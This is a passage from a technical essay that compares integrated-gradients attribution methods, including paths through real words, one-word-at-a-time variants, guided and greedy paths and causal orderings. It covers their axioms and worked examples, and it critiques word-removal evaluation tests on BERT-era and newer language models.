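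### Does rotating the activations force a straight line?

The earlier arguments for the straight line relied on symmetry between features and on changes of units. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending integrated gradients for work inside networks, relies on rotation. A hidden layer's activations form a vector, and the axes used to describe it are often arbitrary. Apollo Research therefore imagines rotating the axes until the activation, measured from the baseline, lies entirely along the first one. The other coordinates are then zero at both ends of the path, so they should get no credit.

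Suppose a staircase path runs from the baseline (0, 0) to the activation (1, 1), moving $x$ first and $y$ second. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates $u = (x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (y-x)/\sqrt2$. The activation is then $(\sqrt2, 0)$, so $v$ is zero at both ends, but the staircase passes through $x = 1$, $y = 0$, where $v$ is $-1/\sqrt2$. For the output $f = uv$, which is 0 at both ends, the staircase gives $v$ a credit of ½ and $u$ a credit of −½. The straight line gives both zero credit.

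A path that must be monotone whichever way the axes point can only be the straight line from baseline to activation. We can rotate the axes so that only the first coordinate differs between these two points. Every other coordinate then starts and ends at the same value, so it must stay constant along a monotone path.

This works only if the path is a fixed curve that stays the same when the axes are rotated. If the analyst redraws the staircase along the new axes, only the first coordinate changes and it gets all the credit, as required. Treating the path as a fixed curve makes sense where the axes are arbitrary, but less so for individual neurons, whose axes are not arbitrary because the network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues chose neuron-level units for their work on model weights for a similar reason.

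For text, the rotation argument can fix the route between a mask and a word, but it leaves open when each word starts to move. A rotation can mix the coordinates of one word's vector, but mixing the vector for "never" with the vector for "fails" would ignore that the model processes positions separately. A path that moves each word in a straight line, one word after another, passes the test for rotations within each word.

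Apollo Research leaves the choice of baseline unsettled. If the baseline is each layer's average activation, a natural choice, the credits don't add up from one layer to the next. For example, if a layer squares its input and the input is 0 half the time and 2 otherwise, the average output is 2, but the output at the average input is 1. Methods that compare two prompts avoid this problem because running the model on the second prompt gives every layer a matching baseline.

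A commenter on the post rejected completeness, arguing that attributions do not need it and that no sensible method can deliver it. The person who replied thought, without great confidence, that scores without some such bound hardly count as attributions. In practice Apollo Research gives up completeness too. For a single input, the rotation requirement makes the answer trivial, because the direction that mattered is always the direction of the activation. To find directions that the network reuses, Apollo Research takes the root mean square of the credits over many inputs, and these averages no longer sum to any particular quantity.

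Integrated gradients is also more practical than removing features one at a time because it needs fewer runs, whether or not completeness holds. Measuring how strongly each of 1,000 features in one layer affects each of 1,000 in the next takes a million runs by removal, but about 20,000 forward and backward passes by integrated gradients with 20 points.

The commenter's position looks reasonable for finding circuits, because a circuit depends only on how the components rank. Adding the same number to all of Arora and colleagues' scores leaves their method's circuits unchanged, and under plain gradient descent the scores always sum to zero. Completeness matters more when someone wants to know how much of a prediction each word accounts for, because the shares then have to add up to a meaningful total. The model's behavior between words affects every share.

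## Paths through real words, and one word at a time

The vectors halfway between a padding token and a word don't occur in any text, so several researchers have rerouted the path through or near real words. Sanyal and Ren's version, Discretized Integrated Gradients, takes $m$ steps from the vector $w$ of the actual word towards the vector $w'$ of the padding token, and each step lands on or near another word in the vocabulary.

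A single step goes like this:

1. Find the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, for example the closest 500.
2. Choose one of them as the anchor.
3. Check each coordinate of the anchor. If it lies between the current word's value $w_j$ and the baseline's value $w'_j$, keep it. Otherwise replace it with $w_j - (w_j - w'_j)/m$, a small move from the current word towards the baseline.
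4. Add the adjusted vector to the path, make the anchor the current word, and start again.

The method does this for every word in the text. The $k$-th points of all the words, counted from the baseline, together form the input $x^k$, and the credit of word $i$ is

$$A_i = \sum_k \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ij}}(x^k)\,\bigl(x^{k+1}_{ij} - x^k_{ij}\bigr),$$

where $j$ runs over the coordinates of the word's vector. The points are unevenly spaced, so each gradient counts in proportion to the step that follows it.

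The two rules for choosing the anchor are MaxCount, which takes the neighbour with the most coordinates already in the allowed range, and Greedy, which takes the neighbour that the adjustment moves least. Suppose the word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0) and $m = 10$. The adjustment moves one neighbour from (3, 2.5) to (3, 1.8) and another from (4.1, 2.05) to (3.6, 1.8). MaxCount chooses the first, which has one coordinate in range while the second has none. Greedy chooses the second, because the adjustment moves it by 0.56, compared with 0.70 for the first.

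### Monotone steps without a monotone path

Sanyal and Ren require the path to be monotone, but their procedure compares each point only with the current word and the baseline. In the example, MaxCount makes (3, 2.5) the current word, so the second coordinate can be anywhere from 0 to 2.5. An anchor at (2.5, 2.4) is therefore left unchanged. The second coordinate has gone from 2 to 1.8 to 2.4, ending further from the baseline than it started. Continuing from the adjusted point (3, 1.8) instead of the anchor (3, 2.5) would keep the whole path monotone.

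The pseudocode in the appendix differs from the description in the text. It starts every search from the original word, so it would return the same point $m$ times. The experiments presumably followed the text.

Completeness doesn't depend on the path being monotone, but the sum above approximates an integral and can miss the total. Sanyal and Ren measured the gap for DistilBERT, a small language model, on movie reviews. For the path through real words, the gap was 2.3% with 10 steps, 4.9% with 30 and 11.0% with 300, while for the straight line it fell from 8.1% to 0.7%. Adding steps lengthens the path through words without refining it, because each step moves to another word. Inserting midpoints between the existing points does refine it, and three rounds of this cut the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%. With a neighbourhood of 10 words instead of 500, the gap was 21%.

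### Results on movie reviews

Sanyal and Ren tested the language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each trained to classify reviews as positive or negative on three datasets (SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes). For each text, they took the 20% of words with the highest credit and computed three metrics. Log-odds is the change in the log-probability of the predicted class when these words are replaced with padding, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that class's probability when the words are deleted, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only these words remain, and lower is better.

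The SST2 results are below. Each cell gives the straight line, Greedy and MaxCount, in that order.

| Test | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds | −0.950 / −1.222 / −1.259 | −0.738 / −0.756 / −0.826 | −0.670 / −0.879 / −0.777 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.248 / 0.310 / 0.307 | 0.222 / 0.218 / 0.227 | 0.237 / 0.292 / 0.272 |
| Sufficiency | 0.275 / 0.237 / 0.241 | 0.250 / 0.215 / 0.238 | 0.396 / 0.374 / 0.377 |

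Sanyal and Ren report that their method did best on eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, all except RoBERTa on IMDB. People who ranked the highlighted words in 50 sentences from each of two datasets also preferred it to the straight-line path, although people can find highlighted words convincing even when the model didn't use them.

It is less clear that the real words caused the improvement. The points lay closer to actual words than those on the straight line, but on RoBERTa with IMDB the log-odds score was worse even though the points were closer. Sanyal and Ren also tried drawing each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary. On DistilBERT, this achieved about 90% of the improvement in log-odds on IMDB and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes, so choosing nearby words added fairly little to whatever effect the adjustment step already had. Inserting midpoints made the integral more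 accurate but slightly worsened the log-odds score, from −1.259 to −1.181.

### Spacing the anchors evenly

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, object that a path that steps from neighbour to neighbour can move far from both ends and leave large gaps. Their method places evenly spaced points on the straight line, looks for words near each point, and applies the same two anchor rules and the same adjustment. It also uses the mask token as the baseline instead of padding. Their monotonicity check compares each point only with the two ends of the path, so every point stays in the box between the baseline and the word, but a coordinate can still reverse direction from one point to the next.

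On SST2, comprehensiveness for DistilBERT was 0.248 with the straight line, 0.301 with Sanyal and Ren's method and 0.389 with the evenly spaced version. For BERT, the figures were 0.237, 0.293 and 0.293. Log-odds and sufficiency improved on both models. The evenly spaced version also did slightly better than the others on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, where comprehensiveness for the first word of the answer was 0.742, against 0.732 for the straight line.

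Its median completeness error on SST2 was about 25% for both models, even after one round of midpoints. Sinha Roy and Kundu found 33% and 44% for Sanyal and Ren's method, and 110% for BERT on IMDB, where the typical gap was larger than the total. Credits with errors this large may still rank words usefully, but they do not add up to the change in the model's output. On Rotten Tomatoes, the new method scored better on log-odds with 10 steps than with 30, which is hard to explain if its advantage comes from a better path integral.

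The comparison changed the path and the baseline together, so it cannot separate their effects. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, tested the straight line and Sanyal and Ren's path with each baseline. The table gives comprehensiveness on SST2 for these combinations and for a third method from that study, which the next part explains.

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
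| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Discretized | padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Sequential | padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Straight line | mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

With the mask as baseline, the straight line beats the path through real words on all three models. It also beats the 0.389 and 0.293 that Sinha Roy and Kundu report for the evenly spaced version. The two studies' straight-line results with padding as baseline are nearly identical, so the comparison is reasonable. Most of the gain from the evenly spaced method therefore probably came from the mask.

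Both methods for routing through real words build a separate path for each word, but all the words move along their paths at the same time. At step $k$, every word in the text is at its own $k$-th point, so the model receives a sentence made entirely of substitutes. Neither method sets an order in which the words change. Uneven steps can put one word ahead of another for part of the path, which shifts credit for their interaction, but this depends on where the vocabulary's words happen to lie in the embedding space.

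### Moving one word while the others stay fixed

Enguehard worries that a sentence of substitutes can mean something quite different from the original, so Sequential Integrated Gradients moves only one word at a time. To score word $i$, it starts from the full text with only that word replaced by a mask, moves the mask's vector in a straight line to the word's vector, and integrates gradients along the way. It repeats this for each word, then divides all the credits by their norm, which does not change their ranking.

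Write $x$ for the full text and $x^{(i)}$ for the text with word $i$ masked. Enguehard notes that the credits of the word's coordinates sum to $f(x) - f(x^{(i)})$ before the division. The gradient theorem gives a stronger result. Let $\gamma$ be any route from $x^{(i)}$ to $x$ on which only word $i$'s vector changes. All the other coordinates have speed zero, so the chain rule leaves only the terms of word $i$:

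$$\sum_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ij}}\bigl(\gamma(\alpha)\bigr)\,\gamma_{ij}'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} f\bigl(\gamma(\alpha)\bigr)\,d\alpha = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) .$$

The right-hand side does not involve $\gamma$, so a straight line, a path through twenty synonyms and a single jump all give the word the same total. In the function $g(p)\,q$ from the discussion of straight lines between texts, the shape of $g$ determined how the two words shared the credit. With the second word fixed at $q = 1$, the first word gets $g(1) - g(0) = 1$ whatever the shape of $g$ in between.

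So a word's credit is the change in output from masking it. Many researchers compute this quantity directly, under the names occlusion and leave-one-out. For a text of $N$ words, this takes $N + 1$ model runs and no gradients. Enguehard used 50 gradient steps per word, and 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days for BERT on one graphics card. The extra computation splits each word's credit by coordinate, but the method then adds these parts back together.

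Enguehard concludes that keeping the interpolated sentences close in meaning to the original is the key to good explanations. By the theorem, this cannot be the source of the gain, because a word's total depends only on the two ends of the path. If the method does well, it is because masking one word in an otherwise intact text is a good way to score that word. The published code also includes a variant, not in the paper, that combines this method with Sanyal and Ren's path. Apart from numerical error, this variant must give the same word credits.

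In the running table, the credits are therefore 6 and 7, which sum to 13 instead of 9. Each feature receives what it would get by going last, but they cannot both go last on one path. The sum is 4 too large because it counts the mixed difference of 4 twice, once for each feature. The sum can also be too small. If a review contains both "great" and "superb", and either word alone would make the model call it positive, masking just one of them changes nothing, so both get zero.

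Sequential Integrated Gradients did best in most cases on the removal tests. With the mask baseline, it led on all three tests for every model on SST2. The straight line scored higher on comprehensiveness for RoBERTa on IMDB (0.441 to 0.404) and for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes (0.341 to 0.331). Sequential Integrated Gradients was also much less sensitive to the choice between mask and padding. Enguehard compared it with four other gradient-based methods and with Sanyal and Ren's, but did not include plain masking, the one method that should match it with far less computation.

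### What a word-removal test rewards

All these comparisons use tests that remove the most highly credited words all at once and record the change in output. Such a test is itself one large jump, from the full text to a text without those words, and it favours methods that score words by similar jumps.

The bias is easiest to see when the test removes a single word. Zhou and Shah (2022) prove in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that occlusion is the best possible method on two common tests, because it computes exactly what they measure. One test measures how often removing the top word flips the model's decision, and the other compares the credits with the effects of removing each word separately. A test that removes the top 20% of a five-word text also removes one word, so masking each word in turn finds the best word to remove, if the test also uses the mask.

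For longer texts the advantage is weaker. Suppose a review gets 3 points if it contains "great", "superb" or both, and 1 more if it contains "film", so a review with all three words scores 4. Masking one word at a time gives "film" a credit of 1 and each adjective 0. A test that removes the two words with the most credit then takes out "film" and one adjective, and the score falls by 1. The Shapley values are 1.5 for each adjective and 1 for "film", so the same test removes both adjectives and the score falls by 3.

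Zhou and Shah's measurements on a RoBERTa model for SST2 fit this pattern. They averaged comprehensiveness over every number of removed words, from none to all. Occlusion scored 0.509 and integrated gradients 0.525, while SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored 0.612 and LIME 0.682. Random scores got 0.218. They also searched directly, without using attribution scores, for the ranking that does best on a combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. This search, which builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each stage, scored 0.740.

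How the test removes words matters as much as how many it removes. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a BERT model on SST2 and showed that they could make any of three methods score best by changing how words were removed. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg replaces it with words that are likely in its place according to BERT, and HEDGE keeps a span of words and pads everything else. Higher scores are better in every row.

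| How the test changes the text | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes the top words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces the top words using BERT | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found the same reversal between leave-one-out and Marg on two datasets. To avoid it, they deleted the most highly credited words from the training data and retrained the classifier, reasoning that a better method should leave a less accurate classifier. Leave-one-out did slightly better when they deleted 10% of the words (74.6% accuracy against 76.2%), and none of the other differences was statistically significant. Retraining makes inputs with deleted words familiar to the classifier, but it tests the credits on a different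 model from the one they explain.

Enguehard's log-odds scores seem to have a similar problem. Input × gradient normally uses no baseline, yet its log-odds score for BERT on SST2 was −0.454 in the padding experiments and −0.263 in the mask experiments. The test therefore seems to have changed with the baseline, so each version would favour methods that start from the token it uses. Comprehensiveness for input × gradient stayed the same on BERT and DistilBERT, so comprehensiveness scores are a safer guide to the effect of the mask baseline.

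Zhou and Shah prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the ranking of the features, so these tests also give little information about how large the credits should be. In the running table, the straight line through the multilinear extension gives credits of 4 and 5, and masking one feature at a time gives 6 and 7. Both methods rank $x_2$ first, so they get identical scores, although only 4 and 5 add up to the change in output.

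Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using removal tests to rank attribution methods. Zhou and Shah argue that anyone who trusts such a test should optimise it directly, and they found no strong evidence that their search was exploiting quirks of the model. The two positions are compatible. A direct search can find which words to delete to change a prediction, without using a path, but a high score on the same test is little help in working out how much each word contributed.

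### Newer models and newer tests

BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and most of the experiments above use English movie reviews. The results are mainly of historical interest, and Sequential Integrated Gradients has not consistently kept its lead since.

In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on six models from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were to complete a fact with one word, to predict a word that depends on an earlier one despite a distracting sentence, and to continue a biography. The scores below are averages over the models, and a random ranking scores 0.

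| Method | Facts | Distant words | Biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input × gradient | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Straight line | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |

Sequential Integrated Gradients did worse than the straight line on all six models for facts and for distant words, and better on average for biographies. The table for distant words lists identical scores for the two Gemma models under eight of the ten methods, so one column is probably wrong, but the result also holds for the other four models. Occlusion beat Sequential Integrated Gradients on every task. By the gradient theorem, the two should give the same credits, so they must have differed in the replacement vector, the output they explained, the accuracy of the integral, or how they combined the coordinates into one score.

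The new method in that study, Noiser, adds noise to one word's vector at a time, too little to change the prediction, and measures how much the prediction's probability falls. It beat all the other methods by a wide margin. But the test also damages vectors only partially, by randomly blanking parts of them in proportion to each word's credit, so some of the margin may come from the same kind of resemblance between method and test.

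Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out another weakness of tests that remove words at random according to their credit. Suppose one method's scores average 0.8 and another's average 0.2. When the test checks whether the important words suffice, it keeps about 16 words out of 20 for the first method and 4 for the second, so the first looks better even if both rank the words identically. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. With this correction on Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, their own method, which combines gradients with attention weights, did well at finding words whose removal changes the output, but no method dominated at finding words that suffice. The comparison of Noiser with its rivals used an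 uncorrected test.

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, tested Sequential Integrated Gradients on a RoBERTa-based model that rates how goal-directed a text is. On four datasets, it did not bring the expected gain, except in comprehensiveness on texts of up to about 10 tokens. In texts that short, removing the top 20% means removing one or two words, so scoring words one at a time should help most there. Sequential Integrated Gradients took 4.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for the straight line. They left out Sanyal and Ren's method because it had shown no consistent gain on RoBERTa. Of four baselines for the straight line, the mask was the worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the opposite of what Enguehard found. The mask's advantage may therefore depend on the task or on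 how the test removes words.

The removal rule still affects results on newer models. *ICE* (2026) compares deleting words with replacing them with retrieved text, in several languages. With retrieved text, attribution scores for Llama 3.1 fell to 35% on Hindi and 37% on Chinese, which the paper classes as "anti-faithful", while GPT-2's score on Hindi rose from 65% to 69%. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which tests small models including Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, also warns that scores are comparable only when every method is evaluated with the same removal rule.

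Models that predict only the next word also have no trained mask, so the baseline that helped most on BERT is unavailable. Enguehard suggests using padding instead, and also a variation that keeps the earlier words in place and the later ones masked. Taken literally, this variation reveals the text from left to right and credits each word with the change in output when it appears. The credits then all come from a single path, so they again sum to the total change in output. In the running table, with $x_1$ as the earlier word, they are 2 and 7.

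## Orderings chosen by the model or by the data

Revealing a text from left to right is a deliberate choice of one ordering out of $n!$. Other methods also choose one ordering, or a small group of them, using either the model's gradients or knowledge about the data, such as which events happen first. In the running table, the ordering determines whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ gets the mixed difference of 4. They get 2 and 7 respectively if $x_1$ changes first, and 6 and 3 if $x_2$ does.

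### Moving the least sensitive features first

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues let the model determine the path in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a method for explaining image classifiers. On the straight line from a black image to a photograph, they found that the full gradient was about ten times as large as the slope in the direction of travel. Most of the gradient therefore did not affect the change in output, but the changing pixels still received credit from it. Gradients at different points on the line tend to be similar, so this credit does not cancel as it would if they pointed in random directions.

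The ideal path would collect as little credit as possible, counting positive and negative credit alike. Finding it would require the model's output everywhere, so they use a step-by-step approximation:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, find the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and credit each with its slope times its movement.
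4. Compute a new gradient and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

Each step covers an equal share of the total distance, so the method needs about as many gradients as the straight line. But it cannot compute them in parallel, because each step depends on the previous one.

In the extension $2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ of the running table, the slopes at the baseline are 2 and 3, so $x_1$, which has the smaller slope, moves first. As it moves, the slope of $x_2$ rises from 3 to 7, so $x_1$ reaches its final value before $x_2$ starts to move. The credits are 2 for $x_1$ and 7 for $x_2$. The whole interaction is credited to $x_2$, which already had the larger slope, and its lead over $x_1$ is 5, compared with 1 under the equal average.

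Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether high credit falls inside the image regions that people had marked as relevant, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tried keeping the path near the straight line by forcing it to return to that line at 20 evenly spaced points, which they call anchors.

| Images | Straight line | Guided, no anchors | Guided, 20 anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
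| ImageNet (Inception network) | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| Open Images | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Retina scans | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

On the 165 retina scans, the guided path without anchors did worse than an edge detector, which doesn't use the model and scored 0.643. The test also gives better scores for attribution on the marked object, even if the model relied on the background.

Later comparisons are mixed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, restored pixels in order of credit, then removed them in the same order. They took the difference between the two scores, where higher is better. Each cell gives this difference for the straight line, the guided path and their method, in that order.

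| Images | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.159 / 0.251 / 0.342 | 0.240 / 0.281 / 0.374 | 0.192 / 0.303 / 0.378 |
| Pets | 0.379 / 0.363 / 0.521 | 0.526 / 0.471 / 0.653 | 0.344 / 0.359 / 0.533 |
| Flowers | 0.177 / 0.189 / 0.253 | 0.318 / 0.259 / 0.322 | 0.255 / 0.261 / 0.282 |

The guided path beat the straight line on ImageNet with all three networks, but lost in three of the other six comparisons. Kim and colleagues' own path, which is built without using the model, beat both in every comparison. It uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the image and the baseline into layers, and adds the broad structure before the fine detail.

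Neither idea has helped much with text. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, compared the guided path with the straight line on a dataset of questions sorted by type. The guided path scored 0.938 for restoring words and the straight line 0.937. For removing words, where lower is better, they scored 0.156 and 0.159. Kim and colleagues applied their layers to the matrix of word vectors in movie reviews, and a strict ordering of the layers did worse than the straight line in three of four settings. Each layer mixes many words, so this experiment does not test an ordering of the words.

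### The price of asking the model

For on/off features, the guided path suggests changing the feature with the smaller immediate effect first. This rule can be applied to the running model $f$ and to a second model $g$ with outputs $g(0,0) = 0$, $g(1,0) = 5$, $g(0,1) = 1$ and $g(1,1) = 6$.

| Model | Effect of $x_1$ alone | Effect of $x_2$ alone | Both on | Changes first | Credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
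| $f$ | 2 | 3 | 9 | $x_1$ | (2, 7) |
| $g$ | 5 | 1 | 6 | $x_2$ | (5, 1) |
| $f + g$ | 7 | 4 | 15 | $x_2$ | (11, 4) |

The separate credits add up to (7, 8), but the credits for the sum are (11, 4), so linearity fails. Each credit differs by 4, which is the mixed difference of $f$. The model $g$ has no interaction, so its credits are 5 and 1 under every ordering, but adding $g$ to $f$ changes which feature gets credit for the interaction in $f$. Explaining an ensemble one tree at a time would therefore no longer work.

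The rule also makes credits jump when the model barely changes. If $f(1,0)$ is 2.99 instead of 2, $x_1$ still goes first, so it gets 2.99 and $x_2$ gets 6.01. At 3.01, $x_2$ goes first, so $x_1$ gets 6 and $x_2$ gets 3. Retraining a model could easily change $f(1,0)$ by 0.02.

A further problem with the gradient-based version is that, for discrete features, its ordering can depend on how $f$ is extended between valid inputs. Replacing $3x_2$ with $3x_2^2$ in the extension leaves all four valid outputs unchanged, but the slope of $x_2$ now starts at 0 and stays below that of $x_1$ until $x_2$ reaches its final value. So $x_2$ goes first, and the credits change from (2, 7) to (6, 3). On any fixed path, the credits would stay the same, because the altered term depends only on $x_2$. The rule that compares whole jumps avoids this problem because it uses only valid inputs.

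Kapishnikov and colleagues claim that their method satisfies completeness, the dummy rule, implementation invariance, symmetry and sensitivity, and they leave additivity for further study. Sensitivity means that a feature must get credit if it is the only one that differs between the baseline and the input and the output changes. All five properties hold for the exact path. The symmetry proof relies on two interchangeable features with equal values having equal slopes, so the method moves both or neither. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness guarantees sensitivity on monotone paths but not in general. The guided path is monotone, so the sensitivity claim holds for it.

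Without linearity, the theorem that every suitable method is an average over paths no longer applies, because the theorem requires the same weights for every model. The guided path is still subject to the result of Bilodeau and colleagues that credits can be uninformative about behaviour near the input, because their proof needs linearity only for additive models, where the path makes no difference.

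*IG²* also uses a path that the model helps to choose. The method starts at the input and repeatedly changes it to move the network's internal activations closer to those of an example from another class. The point where this search ends becomes the baseline. Zhuo and Ge claim completeness, the dummy rule, implementation invariance and symmetry, but do not list linearity. Their version of implementation invariance covers only networks whose internal activations also match, so two networks with identical outputs can still produce different credits.

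### Selecting features in rounds

*Greedy PIG* (2023) looks for the small set of features that best preserves the output when the others stay at the baseline. Trying every set is impractical, so the algorithm builds one in rounds. In each round it runs integrated gradients on the features not yet selected, keeps the credits of the highest-scoring few, and fixes those features at their actual values. The remaining features go back to the baseline for the next round.

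This is nearly the reverse of the guided path, because the strongest features go first. With one feature per round, the first round on the running example gives $x_1$ a credit of 4 and $x_2$ a credit of 5. The algorithm keeps only the credit for $x_2$. In the second round, $x_2$ is already on and only $x_1$ moves, which gives $x_1$ a credit of 6. The final credits sum to 11 instead of 9, so completeness fails. $x_1$ also ends up with a higher score than $x_2$, although the algorithm selected $x_2$ first.

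Linearity also fails, since the credits for $f$ and $g$ add up to (11, 6) while those for $f + g$ are (9, 8). Symmetry fails by design. If either of two features is enough to switch the output on, the straight line gives each ½. *Greedy PIG* keeps the ½ for one of them and gives the other 0, because switching it on no longer changes the output. The paper does not claim that its method satisfies these axioms. It argues that someone looking for a small set of features wants one copy of a redundant feature, whereas someone dividing up the output would want equal credit for every copy.

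The method works in rounds because a single run can mislead when features interact. *Greedy PIG* proves that the gap between a feature's straight-line credit and its effect when switched on alone is at most half the largest total of its mixed derivatives with the other features. In the running example, $x_1$ gets 4 on the straight line and has an effect of 2 alone, so the gap of 2 is exactly half the mixed derivative, which is 4.

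The paper's main experiment kept only the highest-scoring pixels of 1,466 ImageNet photographs and measured the probability of the original class as the number of pixels kept increased. The area under this curve was 0.849 for *Greedy PIG*, 0.264 for integrated gradients and 0.262 for the guided path. *Greedy PIG* used 100 rounds of 20 gradients, for the same total of 2,000 as integrated gradients. The gap is large, but the test measures almost exactly what *Greedy PIG* optimises.

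Two other tests are more independent. In grids of four photographs, *Greedy PIG* put most of its top credits for a class on the right photograph in 83% of cases, against 66% for integrated gradients, though there were only 25 grids. On data about advertising clicks, new models trained on the five features selected by *Greedy PIG* had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 0.4723, against 0.4827 with features chosen by integrated gradients. With 30 features the errors were 0.4509 and 0.4533. Replacing the path in each round with a single gradient gave almost the same errors as *Greedy PIG*, 0.4728 with five features and 0.4508 with 30. The gain on this dataset therefore came from rescoring the features after each selection, and the path itself contributed almost nothing.

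### The most probable sequence of changes

An ordering can also come from the data. Ward and colleagues suggest estimating how likely one input is to turn into another and choosing the path that maximises

$$\prod_{k} P(z_{k+1} \mid z_k),$$

the probability of the whole sequence from baseline to input. Features that are the same at both ends must stay put. They take the idea from Shapley's 1953 work on stochastic games, in which play moves between states at random. In their reading, the straight line assumes that every direction is equally likely, and the Shapley value assumes that features change completely and one at a time.

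Suppose, in the running example, that $x_1$ switches on first with probability 0.6 and $x_2$ then follows with probability 0.2. For the other route, the probabilities are 0.1 for $x_2$ and then 0.9 for $x_1$. The products are 0.12 and 0.09, so the most probable path changes $x_1$ first and gives credits of 2 and 7. Because the two routes have similar probabilities, weighting each route by its probability gives credits of 3.71 and 5.29, which are much closer to the equal average.

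Longer sequences also multiply more probabilities, so the rule favours shorter ones. If both features switch on together with probability 0.15, that single step is more probable than either two-step route, and the analyst again needs a rule for dividing the credit between tied features.

Ward and colleagues state that this path satisfies all the desired axioms. It does satisfy linearity, because it does not depend on the model. It satisfies symmetry only in the sense that renaming the features, together with their transition probabilities, leaves the credits unchanged. Two features with interchangeable roles in the model can still get different credits. For $x_1x_2$, the route that changes $x_1$ first gives all the credit to $x_2$. Ward and colleagues did not test the idea, and estimating transition probabilities for inputs with many features would be difficult.

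### Causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use causal knowledge to choose among orderings. They replace the equal weights of the Shapley value, $1/n!$ for each ordering, with any non-negative weights that sum to 1. The resulting credits still satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy rule, but not symmetry. The weights can rule out every ordering in which an effect precedes its known cause. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the running table, the credits for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 7. Putting $x_2$ first would give 6 and 3. Partial causal knowledge is enough. For example, the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes placing a single known cause first and weighting all orderings of the remaining features equally.

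Frye and colleagues also change the outputs that the orderings compare by averaging over the values an absent feature tends to take given the features already present. This avoids impossible inputs, such as a person who has never married and is also a husband, but it can credit one feature with another's effect. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and each is on half the time. In the running example the average output is 4.5, and learning that either feature is on raises it to 9. If $x_1$ is the cause and so comes first, it gets 4.5 and $x_2$ gets 0. The credits would be the same if the model were $9x_2$, which ignores $x_1$. The dummy rule therefore holds for the averaged outputs but not for the model itself. Ward and colleagues also note this failing of conditional averages.

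For a neural network trained on US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, Frye and colleagues averaged only over the orderings that place age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which are one in 495 of all orderings. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but received the largest credit under these causal weights, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, so it received credit that would otherwise go to them. The result does not show that the model relies much on the sex column.

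Reversing the ordering is a way to look for discrimination. In artificial data on college admissions, men and women applied to different departments, and some departments were harder to enter. Placing department before gender measures what gender adds once the department is known. The credit for gender was close to zero in the fair data and clearly different from zero when men also received more unrecorded referrals. Averaging over all orderings equally gave gender some credit in both cases, so it did not distinguish them.

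### Reading order

The obvious ordering for text is left to right, which assigns an entire interaction to the last word in the group. In "never fails", the interaction goes to "fails", a result that has little to do with which word matters more. In a language that puts negation after the verb, it would go to the negation instead.

A model that predicts the next word suits this ordering if the path adds words to an empty text instead of replacing masks. One run gives the probability of a chosen target word after every prefix, and each prefix is ordinary text. The credits still telescope, but they also reflect grammar. After "The books on the", a verb is very unlikely, so the next word, "table", gets a lot of credit for "are" just because it completes the phrase. When the baseline is a second prompt, replacing its words from left to right keeps the sentence complete, although the mixed sentences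 may not make sense.

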